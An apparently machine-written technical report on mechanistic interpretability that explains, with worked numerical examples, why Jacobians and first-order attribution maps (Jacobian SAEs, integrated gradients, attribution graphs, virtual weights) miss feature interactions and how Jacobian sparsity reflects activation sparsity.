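# What Jacobians miss about how features combine in neural networks

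## Features, Jacobians and two meanings of "interaction"

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers look for *features*, internal quantities that each represent some property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and then ask how the features in one layer produce the features in a later layer. A common tool for this is the Jacobian, a matrix of first derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one later feature changes when one earlier feature changes slightly, on one particular input. Networks also combine features, so one property may matter only when another is present. It is not obvious how much of this the Jacobian can capture, because each entry describes the effect of changing only one earlier feature.

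### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*, and each position in the list is a *unit*, or neuron. Transformers, the design behind current language models, repeatedly use a component called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming list of activations, the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are constants. The matrices and constants can only produce weighted sums, so anything else the block does has to come from σ, a function applied to each hidden unit separately.

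The original transformer used ReLU for σ. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope 0 on the left and slope 1 on the right. A popular alternative, GELU, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It turns 1 into about 0.84 and −1 into about −0.16. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) describes it as a smoothed ReLU. The smoothing makes GELU curve on both sides of zero, where ReLU is straight.

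Researchers often find neurons that activate strongly on several unrelated kinds of input, and call them polysemantic. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some directions overlap and a single neuron contributes to many of them. Shi and colleagues note that neurons also look polysemantic without superposition, when the feature directions are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes.

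Either way, the natural object to study is a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. Barez and colleagues treat this too as a hypothesis that holds in some settings, and list representations that no single direction describes well. Below, a feature is a direction (or sometimes a unit) that represents one property and has a numerical value on each input.

Researchers usually look for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a *latent* and has its own direction. The decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each direction by its latent's activation and adding up the results. To keep the list sparse, one would ideally penalise the number of nonzero entries during training. But as Barez and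 colleagues note, that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a latent nearly always leaves the count unchanged, so gradient descent cannot use it. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead, which also shrank them all towards zero.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9 become 2.0, 0, 1.5 and 0. The rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which notes that the network is linear apart from this selection.

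An ordinary SAE decoder only adds features together. Koromilas and Nicolaou (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a plain sum cannot distinguish "Starbucks" as a compound of "star" and "coffee" from a text in which the two features merely occur together, so they add product terms to the decoder. Their objection concerns how features make up one activation vector, whereas Jacobians bear on the separate question of what the following layers do with those features. Even when the decoder is additive, those layers can make one feature amplify or cancel another.

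### The Jacobian as a prediction

Call the upstream features a₁, a₂ and so on, the downstream features c₁, c₂ and so on, and let f be the function that the network computes from the one set to the other. If both sets come from SAEs, f is a chain of steps: decode the upstream latents into an activation vector, run the layer, encode the result. (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the inputs of an MLP block and another on its outputs, with a penalty that pushes the entries of this chain's Jacobian towards zero.) The Jacobian J has one row per downstream feature and one column per upstream feature, and its entry in row i and column j is

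J_ij = ∂f_i/∂a_j,

evaluated at the activations of one input. On another input the entries may be different.

If each upstream feature a_j changes by δ_j, the Jacobian's *first-order prediction* for the change in c_i is J_i1·δ_1 + J_i2·δ_2 + …, with one term for each upstream feature. This prediction is accurate for small changes in the inputs of a smooth function. But interpretability researchers often want to know what happens when they delete a feature, which means setting δ_j to −a_j, and that change may not be small.

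The simplest problematic function is a product, such as a downstream feature f(a, b) = ab. Its derivative is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so at a = 3 and b = 2, where f = 6, the Jacobian is (2, 3). The sum a + b, by contrast, has the Jacobian (1, 1) at every input.

| Change from (3, 2) | True change in ab | Predicted | True change in a + b | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a | −6 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
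| Remove b | −6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Remove both | −6 | −12 | −5 | −5 |

For the product, the Jacobian predicts the effect of removing either feature alone exactly, so a researcher who checked it by deleting features one at a time would find no error. When both are deleted, it predicts twice the actual drop, which would put the downstream feature at −6 instead of 0. Removing a already removes everything b was contributing, and the first-order prediction counts that loss a second time.

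The error is easy to miss when the changes are small. If a and b both drop by 0.1, the product falls from 6 to 2.9 × 1.9 = 5.51, a change of −0.49 against a predicted −0.5. The error is the product of the two changes, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 here and 3 × 2 = 6 for the full removal.

The value and Jacobian at a single point cannot show whether a function combines its features. At (3, 2), the functions ab and 2a + 3b − 6 both have the value 6 and the Jacobian (2, 3), but only ab has a term that combines a and b. Removing either feature alone doesn't distinguish them either, since both functions then give 0. They differ only when both features are removed, in which case ab gives 0 and the linear function gives −6.

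What does tell them apart is the *mixed difference*: the effect of changing two features together minus the sum of their separate effects. For the product it is −6 − (−6 − 6) = 6, and for any weighted sum it is 0. Written out with the values of the function, it is

f(a, b) − f(0, b) − f(a, 0) + f(0, 0),

which takes four evaluations and no derivatives. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, picture the four inputs as corners of a rectangle. If a flat plane passes through the function's values at all four corners, the mixed difference is zero, and the further the values depart from a plane, the larger it is.

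As the rectangle shrinks, the mixed difference divided by the product of the rectangle's side lengths approaches the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b, which measures how fast the slope in a changes as b changes. Mixed derivatives are the off-diagonal entries of the *Hessian*, the array of all second derivatives of a downstream feature. For ab the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so adding the second-order term 1 × (−3) × (−2) = 6 to the first-order prediction of −12 gives the correct answer, −6. The product is an unusually easy case because its mixed derivative is constant. The Hessian is much less reliable in networks built from ReLU, which has no curvature away from its corner.

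### Edges and interactions

Papers on this subject use "interaction" in two senses. Suppose A and B are upstream features and C is a downstream feature. In the first sense, A interacts with C if A affects C. In the second, A and B interact if A's effect on C depends on B. This report calls the first an *edge* and uses "interaction" only for the second.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) clearly use "interaction" in the edge sense in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They choose feature directions with the help of Jacobians between adjacent layers, then draw an "interaction graph" in which a line between two features represents how strongly the earlier one influences the later one. They call features sparsely interacting when the graph has few strong lines. The graph doesn't record whether two lines that arrive at the same downstream feature act separately or jointly. Barez and colleagues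 use the word just as loosely when they describe a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour, as a collection of components and interactions.

The other sense comes from statistics, where tests for interaction go back to the analysis of variance in the 1920s (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017, *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*). The paper defines a group of variables as interacting in a function if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. Its example is x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄). Here x₁ and x₂ interact, and so do x₂, x₃ and x₄, but x₁ and x₃ do not, because the slope in x₁ is x₂ regardless of x₃. A graph of this function would have an edge from each of the four variables to the output, but would not show which variables interact.

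Interaction can also be defined using derivatives. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) uses a criterion from earlier statistical work, under which two variables interact if the square of their mixed derivative, averaged over inputs, is greater than zero. For smooth functions, this is equivalent to saying that the function can't be split into separate parts. The criterion doesn't directly apply to ReLU networks, because their mixed derivatives may not exist.

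ReLU does create interactions, however. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu give ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as an example. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2, its value is 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1, setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2, and setting both to zero lowers it by 1, so the mixed difference is −1 − (−1 + 2) = −2. When both inputs are positive, ReLU returns their sum unchanged, so the mixed difference is 0. Whether two features interact can thus depend on the range of values they take, and a claim about whether they interact is incomplete without that range.

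A and B can interact in their effect on C only if both have edges to C. If C did not depend on A, A's effect would be zero whatever the value of B, so B could not change it. Having both edges does not guarantee an interaction, because in a + b the output depends on both inputs but neither changes the other's effect. A complete list of edges therefore gives only candidates for interaction, and in practice the list is long. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that interacting inputs must both feed some common hidden unit, but nearly all the weights in a trained network are nonzero, so that condition alone would flag every pair of inputs as interacting. They need a measure of interaction strength to narrow the list.

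*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded scale that covers both senses of interaction. It studies functions that generate data, such as images, from underlying variables. Two variables have no interaction if they never affect the same output. They have at most first-order interaction if they may affect the same output but their mixed derivative is zero everywhere, and at most second-order interaction if their mixed derivative is constant. The sum a + b is first-order and the product ab is second-order. In this report's terms, first-order interaction is two edges into the same feature and no interaction.

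With more than two features, the mixed difference for a pair depends on which others are present. In the product abc, features a and b interact strongly when c is large and not at all when c is absent. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, allow for this by defining the pairwise effect relative to a background of other latents. They select some latents on a given input, keep a subset of them, remove the rest, and compute the mixed difference for two further latents on top of that subset. As a baseline, they prove that if the rest of the network acts on the tested activations as a weighted sum plus a constant, the separate effects add up exactly, so there is no interaction.

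### What a zero in the Jacobian implies

At (0, 0) the Jacobian of ab is (0, 0). Turning on a or b alone changes nothing, but turning on both to (3, 2) raises the output by 6, so both features matter despite their zero entries. At (3, 0) the entry for a is also zero, even though a is present, because the slope with respect to a is b, which is absent.

If there is no edge from A to C, changing A never changes C, so the derivative is zero at every input. A nonzero entry at even one input therefore proves that there is an edge. But a zero at one input does not rule out an edge. The other feature may be absent, as in the product. The curve may be level at that point, as a² is at a = 0. Or the input may lie on a flat stretch. For example, the slope and all higher derivatives of ReLU(a − 1) are zero for every a below 1, yet the output is 2 at a = 3.

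If the function has a derivative everywhere, a zero derivative with respect to a at *every* input does establish that the edge is missing, because the function then cannot change as a changes. This condition matters for SAEs. In the TopK example above, raising the fourth value from 0.9 to 1.6 displaces the third, which drops from 1.5 to 0. The third latent therefore depends on the fourth value, but its derivative with respect to that value is zero wherever the derivative exists, because the whole effect happens in a jump.

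In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) spell out the same logic for differentiable functions and apply it to simulated robots. Some methods for training robots assume that each part of a robot's next state depends on only a few parts of its present state. To test this, they ran trained controllers for a million steps in each of eight tasks from a standard simulator and computed the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the present state and action. In four tasks, between 5.25% and 18.75% of the state entries were zero in every sampled state. The other four tasks had no such entries, and no action entry was always zero in any task. The percentages are upper limits on the share of missing dependencies, since an entry that is zero in every sampled state might be nonzero in a state the controllers never reached.

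Many more entries were zero some of the time. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, the Jacobian had more zeros while the finger was away from the object and fewer while it was pushing. In another, where a cup must catch a ball on a string, zeros were common while the string was slack and rare once it was taut or the ball was in the cup. A Jacobian taken while the string is slack would suggest that the cup and the ball have little effect on each other, even though the string still connects them.

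A Jacobian entry that is zero in one state and nonzero in another shows that the slope is not constant, but not whether a second feature changes it. The slope of a² changes with a itself, while the slope of ab with respect to a changes only with b. Telling these cases apart requires holding a fixed, changing b, and checking whether a's effect changes.

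## How first derivatives are used to map connections between features

Testing every pair of features by holding one fixed and changing the other soon becomes impractical. A dictionary of 32,000 latents contains about 512 million pairs, and each pair could interact in its effect on any of thousands of downstream latents. First derivatives take far less computation, because one backward pass, the procedure used to find gradients in training, gives the derivative of one downstream feature with respect to every upstream feature at once. Researchers have built several kinds of map from these derivatives, and each discards different information about how features combine.

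### Training for a sparse Jacobian

Jacobian SAEs, the pairs that Farnik and colleagues train around an MLP block, use the TopK rule on both sides. The function from the upstream latents to the downstream ones is

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k.

Here d_x is the upstream decoder, f the MLP block and e_y the downstream encoder, which ends with a TopK rule of its own. The extra step τ_k first applies the TopK rule to the upstream latents. The training loss is the reconstruction error of both SAEs plus a penalty,

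(λ/k²) · Σ |J_ij|,

where J is the Jacobian of f_s and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Penalising a sum of absolute values (an L1 penalty) tends to push many entries close to zero while leaving a few large ones. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token (a word or piece of a word). The TopK rules make nearly all of them zero. A downstream latent outside the top k stays at zero under a small change, so its whole row is zero. The τ_k at the start does not change a vector with only k nonzero latents, but it blocks the derivative with respect to every latent that is off, so those latents' columns are also zero. This leaves at most k × k nonzero entries. For k = 32, that is 1,024, or one in a million, before the penalty has any effect.

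The chain rule gives this small block directly:

J = (E W₂) · diag(σ′(z)) · (W₁ D).

Here D holds the decoder directions of the active upstream latents, E holds the encoder weights of the active downstream latents, and z is the vector of inputs to the MLP's hidden units. The middle matrix is diagonal and contains the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. W₁D gives the effect of each upstream latent on each hidden unit's input, and EW₂ gives the effect of each hidden unit's output on each downstream latent. For each pair of upstream and downstream latents, the entry of J is the product of these two effects and the slope, summed over all hidden units.

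Suppose latent a feeds into two ReLU units with weights 2 and 1, and the units feed into a downstream latent with weights 0.5 and −1. If the first unit is on and the second is off, their slopes are 1 and 0, so the Jacobian entry for a is 2 × 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 × (−1) = 1. If another latent, b, switches the second unit on, the entry becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The effect of a depends on b only through the slopes, because the outer matrices contain only fixed weights. Every active upstream latent contributes to the pre-activations z, which determine the slopes. The Jacobian contains the slopes at the current input but not how b would change them.

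The penalty on the Jacobian also misses how features combine. At (1, 1), the product ab and the sum a + b both have the Jacobian (1, 1), so they receive the same penalty. Training can reduce the number of strong edges into a latent, but the penalty does not directly favor edges that act separately.

The closed form makes the method fast. On Pythia-70m, a small open language model, Farnik and colleagues trained a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens in 72 minutes. A single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so the penalty added about six minutes to the time needed to train two. During training, they fed the MLP its real activations instead of the first SAE's reconstruction, because otherwise every change to the first SAE would alter the second one's training data.

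Entries between active latents are almost never exactly zero, so the paper counts those with an absolute value above 0.01. Raising λ lowers this count, at first with little harm to reconstruction. The best balance was near λ = 0.5 for Pythia-410m and λ = 1 for Pythia-70m, where the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs and the model's predictions were only slightly worse. Above λ = 1, reconstruction deteriorated, almost entirely in the downstream SAE. An L1 penalty could also lower the count by shrinking every entry equally, so the paper compares measures dominated by the few largest entries with measures that weight all entries more evenly. The entries did shrink slightly, but most of the change came from the Jacobian becoming concentrated in fewer of them.

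One of the strongest edges in Pythia-410m connects two latents that both activate on words such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a contraction. An edge like this is easy to interpret because one feature passes a property on to another. An edge's meaning is less clear when the downstream latent depends on several upstream ones. Farnik and colleagues argue that the Jacobian can stand in for the real dependence because most downstream latents respond almost linearly when a single upstream latent changes. That evidence doesn't show how they respond when two change together.

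### Integrated gradients

The local interaction basis, which came a year earlier, used Jacobians to choose the features themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so they looked for a rotation of the activation space instead of a large dictionary. They first used principal component analysis (PCA) to order directions by how much the activations vary along them, dropped those with almost no variance and rescaled the rest to equal variance. Then they computed the Jacobian to the next layer on every data point, stacked these matrices into one tall matrix, and took its singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how far a step along them moves the next layer's features, in total squared distance over the dataset. They also dropped directions that hardly moved the next layer, even if the activations varied a lot along them.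 The procedure runs from the last layer back to the first, because each Jacobian needs the next layer's directions.

To score the edges between these features, the paper uses *integrated gradients*. This method moves from a baseline a′ to the actual input a in a straight line, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the total change in the feature:

A_j = (a_j − a′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂a_j (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt.

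For ab at (3, 2) with a baseline of zero, the line passes through the points (3t, 2t). The derivative with respect to a is the value of b, which is 2t and averages 1, so a receives 3 × 1 = 3. The derivative with respect to b is 3t and averages 1.5, so b receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The attributions add up to 6, which is the output at (3, 2) minus the output at the baseline. They always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. Multiplying each feature by its derivative at (3, 2) would give 6 and 6, the same double count that came from using the Jacobian to predict the effect of removing both features.

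The correct total doesn't reveal that a and b act jointly. The sum a + 1.5b receives the same attributions at the same input:

| Function at (3, 2) | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 3 | 3 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| a + 1.5b | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Integrated gradients split the joint effect of 6 equally between the two features. The line from the baseline scales both features together, so it never passes through (3, 0) or (0, 2), where the functions differ. The split also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 2), where b is already present, a receives all 6 and b receives nothing.

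With ReLU, Bushnaq and colleagues can skip the integral because they fold each layer's constants into its input. Scaling the input then leaves every hidden unit on the same side of zero, so the derivative stays the same along the whole line. The attribution is therefore the feature's value times the derivative at the actual input. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (3, −2), the attributions are 3 and −2, the same as for the plain sum x₁ + x₂, although the mixed difference at that point is −2.

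They tested the resulting graphs by cutting edges. To cut an edge from A to C, they set A to zero while computing C but kept A's real value for every other downstream feature. In a small image classifier, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and the new basis always needed fewer edges than PCA. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they could cut 80 to 95% of the edges with either basis while raising prediction loss by 0.1. The new basis had only a slight advantage there, and its features were no easier to interpret.

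Another of the paper's test networks adds two numbers x and y modulo 113. According to the paper, it should do so by computing terms such as cos(ω(x + y)). This equals cos ωx · cos ωy − sin ωx · sin ωy, so each number's contribution depends on the other. The edge score sums a feature's contributions from all token positions before squaring, so cos ωx and cos ωy, which are at different positions, share one line in the graph, and the line doesn't show that they are multiplied.

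In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to test whether graphs built from Jacobian SAEs still preserve the model's predictions after pruning. They ranked the edges between two SAEs, kept only the strongest n, and measured how far the predictions moved from the original as n fell. Their model was a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Summed over the layers, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.54% better than ordinary TopK SAEs, a modest gain for a method that optimises the Jacobian directly. They were 24.5% and 9.55% better in the two middle layers and 14.07% worse in the last. In the first layer they were several times worse, though the scores there were tiny and Fillingham and colleagues suspect a badly chosen penalty.

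Cutting many edges at once is a stricter test than the ranking used to choose them, because it removes features together. For the product ab, a ranking that gives the edges from a and b a fixed value of 3 each cannot show that once one edge is cut, cutting the other changes nothing.

### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

Attribution graphs extend first-order maps from one layer to a whole language model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build them from *transcoders*, wide, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The residual stream is the running vector to which every block of a transformer adds its output.

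For a given prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and add error terms to correct any difference in output, so the new model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and the denominators that normalise activations. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, below which its activation is zero. The input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus contributions from the prompt's tokens, error terms and constants.

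The edge from source s to target t is then

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t,

where a_s is the source's activation and w_s→t is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. The derivative runs only through the frozen linear paths. If s writes to several layers, w_s→t adds up the contributions from all of them. To compute the edges, *Circuit Tracing* starts from the target's encoder weights and works backwards. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains in its step-by-step account of the algorithm, each backward pass gives all the edges into one target, and repeating it for every node completes the graph. Working forwards is also possible: Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the graph between two SAEs as encoder × Jacobian × decoder and computes it with one forward derivative for each upstream feature. In either direction, the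 cost grows with the number of features and not with the number of pairs.

The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale the edges into each node so they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths from each node to the output. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. In the pruned graph for a prompt for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output "DAG". When they removed features one at a time in the real model, an influence score computed from the graph ranked the effects on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

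Because the input to each target is a sum, the edges into it cannot represent an interaction. If a target depends jointly on features that feed it directly, that dependence has to come from the target's threshold. In a graph for the prompt "36+59=", for example, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It receives an edge from a feature for each digit, but these edges would look the same if either digit were enough to activate it. The researchers identified its role by plotting its activation over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Such a plot varies both numbers independently, so it can show an interaction that derivatives at a single prompt cannot.

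### Virtual weights

A graph for one prompt need not apply to the next, so researchers have also looked for connections that stay the same on every input. Transcoders provide them. A source feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream, and a later feature reads the stream through its encoder vector. The dot product of the two is a *virtual weight*:

V_st = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder vector).

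If only the residual stream lies between features s and t, s contributes a_s × V_st to the input of t, whatever the prompt. Attention can carry further contributions, which depend on the prompt. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reads connections between visual concepts directly from a cross-layer transcoder's weights instead of computing attributions over a large set of images.

In a language model, many virtual weights are irrelevant. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair overlaps somewhat, including pairs that never activate together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

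Their remedy is to weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text. The score, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where E is an average over the data. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on inputs where the target is strongly active. If the target is active on only two inputs and the source has activation 4 on both, a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes a score of 2. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero.

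This removes much of the interference, but it also removes real inhibition. Suppose s has a virtual weight of −5 to t and switches t off whenever s is active. The two are never active together, so the score is zero despite the strong inhibition. The weighting also makes the score depend on data, which virtual weights do not. *Circuit Tracing* found very small virtual weights with high TWERA scores, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites this divergence as a limit on TWERA's reliability as a purely weight-based method.

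Another approach is to train a mask that sets most of a cross-layer transcoder's virtual weights to exactly zero, so that each latent is connected to the same few upstream latents on every input. This constraint is stricter than a Jacobian SAE's, under which the strong entries may differ from token to token. However, virtual weights describe only a sum, with or without a mask. A short list of upstream latents narrows down which pairs could interact, but the interactions still depend on the steps that the weights leave out.

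### Averaging over inputs

Jacobians and attributions vary from input to input, so any single map for a whole dataset requires an average. Researchers have used signed means, means of absolute values, and root mean squares (RMS), which square the values, average them and take the square root. The choice can change which edges look important:

| Derivative over the dataset | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | RMS |
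|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on half the inputs, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The product ab produces an edge like the one in the second row when b is equally often 1 and −1, because the slope with respect to a changes sign with b. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the RMS so that positive and negative slopes would not cancel, and *SCALAR* uses it too. The RMS emphasises rare, strong effects, and gives all three edges in the table the same score.

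Signed means are still in use, for example in the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer over prompts and token positions. It then applies the resulting matrix to an activation vector and converts the output into scores for words. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in the average, and illustrate this with four open language models.

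After averaging, the strength of a direction in the lens is the product of three quantities: the average size of its effects, how consistent those effects are across later token positions, and how consistent they are across contexts. The paper calls the last of these context coherence and defines it as the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. If a feature pushes an output up by 1 in 80% of contexts and down by 1 in the rest, its coherence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a feature is multiplied by b, and b is equally often 1 and −1, its coherence is zero. The paper's example is a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process many features differently. A signed average therefore suppresses features whose effects reverse with context, and these features interact strongly with something else.

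The suppression can carry over to later steps. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the same averaged Jacobian to reshape activations before training an SAE, so that the dictionary concentrates on directions with a large average downstream effect. The paper acknowledges that directions with a smaller average effect may still carry meaning. These would include directions whose effects are large but cancel across contexts.

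How often cancellation occurs depends on the network. Farnik and colleagues measured Jacobian entries for individual pairs of latents in Pythia-70m over 10,000 documents. The median pair had an average absolute entry of 0.0087, while the median standard deviation was 0.0022. An entry that was equally often positive and negative would have a standard deviation at least as large as its average absolute value, so the sign of a typical entry in this network seems fairly stable. But the median pair had a nonzero entry only three times in the sample, too few to show how its effect varies with context.

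Even when no signs cancel, an average discards information about which other features were present. For example, the functions ab + de and ad + be produce identical maps if each feature is independently 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. In both, the derivative with respect to any feature is the value of the feature it is multiplied by, so every edge has a signed mean of 0.5, a mean absolute value of 0.5 and an RMS of about 0.71. The maps don't show that a interacts with b in the first function and with d in the second.

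The Jacobians at individual inputs still differ between ab + de and ad + be. In ab + de, the average derivative with respect to a is 1 on inputs where b is present and 0 where b is absent, but 0.5 whether or not d is present. In ad + be, the roles of b and d are swapped. Splitting the data by a second feature before averaging can therefore reveal an interaction that the overall average hides, provided the features vary separately. If b and d always occurred together in the data, the split would look the same for both functions, and distinguishing them would require changing b while holding d fixed.

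## How much Jacobian sparsity is activation sparsity

A Jacobian can be mostly zeros because the network connects each downstream feature to only a few upstream ones, as researchers looking for a simple map hope. It can also be mostly zeros because most units are off on that input. Zeros from inactive units are weak evidence about the connections, since different units may be on for the next input. A count of zeros includes both kinds, and the share that comes from inactive units depends on which quantities the Jacobian relates.

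### A single ReLU layer

Take a layer that computes h = ReLU(W₁x). Since ReLU's slope is either 1 or 0, the Jacobian of the layer is

∂h/∂x = diag(m) · W₁,

where m is the *mask*, a list with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying by diag(m) keeps the rows of W₁ that belong to active units and replaces the others with zeros. *LipBaB* (2021), an algorithm for finding how strongly a ReLU network can magnify a change in its input, uses the same matrices of ones and zeros for deeper networks. The Jacobian stays constant for as long as the mask does.

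Here is a layer with three inputs and four hidden units, evaluated at x = (1, 1, 1):

| Hidden unit | Row of W₁ | Input to the unit | Row of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2, −1) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, −1) | −2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −3, 1) | −1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | (0, 0, 0) |

Three quarters of the units are inactive, and three quarters of the Jacobian's entries are zero. No weight in W₁ is zero, so every unit depends on every input. In any ReLU layer with dense weights, the share of zeros in the Jacobian equals the share of inactive units.

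In trained networks that share is large. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that about half of a ReLU layer's outputs are nonzero when the weights are random, and far fewer after training. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured two language models that use squared ReLU, whose slope is zero exactly where its output is zero. In Modded-NanoGPT (162 million parameters), the share of zero activations rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H (8 billion parameters), it averaged 92.7% and was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. The Jacobian from the input of a squared-ReLU block in Nemotron-H to its hidden units would therefore be at least 92.7% zeros on average, even if every active hidden unit depended on every input.

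There seems to be no published measurement of how much of the Jacobian sparsity in ReLU networks comes from activation sparsity, so the claim relies on this derivation. The derivation is exact for a single layer with dense weights, where all of the Jacobian sparsity comes from activation sparsity.

### A full block has lower rank but not more zeros

An MLP block has a second weight matrix, and its Jacobian is W₂ · diag(m) · W₁. Each entry is now a sum over hidden units, and an inactive unit only removes one term from each sum. Suppose the four hidden units above feed three outputs, with weights (1, −1, 2, 1), (2, 1, −1, 3) and (−1, 2, 1, 1):

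| Active hidden units | Rows of the block's Jacobian | Zero entries | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (4, −6, 3), (−4, 5, −1), (−5, −4, 1) | 0 of 9 | 3 |
| Unit 1 only | (1, 2, −1), (2, 4, −2), (−1, −2, 1) | 0 of 9 | 1 |

Switching off three of the four hidden units lowers the Jacobian's *rank*, the number of independent directions in which the outputs respond, but creates no zeros. With only unit 1 active, every row is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), so all three outputs depend on the same combination of the inputs. In general, the rank cannot exceed the number of active hidden units. Counting zeros does not detect this simplification, because each output still depends on all three inputs.

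An inactive hidden unit can even make a zero Jacobian entry nonzero. In the earlier example of a latent with two paths to the same downstream latent, the paths cancelled when both hidden units were on, and the entry became 1 when one of the units was off.

Fewer active units do tend to make the entries smaller, though, which matters for researchers who count entries above a threshold. If the weights of a ReLU block are independent random numbers with mean zero, the typical size of an entry is proportional to the square root of the number of active units. Lowering the active share from 50% to 18%, the change in Modded-NanoGPT, would multiply the typical size by √(0.18/0.5) = 0.6. If the entries were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 at first, the share larger than 0.01 in absolute value would drop from 32% to about 10%, even though the weights would be as random as before.

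Blocks with GELU behave similarly, but without exact zeros. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found that the inputs to GELU units are also strongly biased towards negative values, where the slope is small. At −3, the slope is about −0.01, so the unit contributes almost nothing to the block's Jacobian.

### Zero slopes and zero activations

The mask in these formulas records which units have zero slope. With ReLU, these are the same units that have zero activation, but with other activation functions they can differ. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "gradient sparsity" for the case in which most slopes of the activation function are zero. The follow-up, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), calls it "derivative sparsity".

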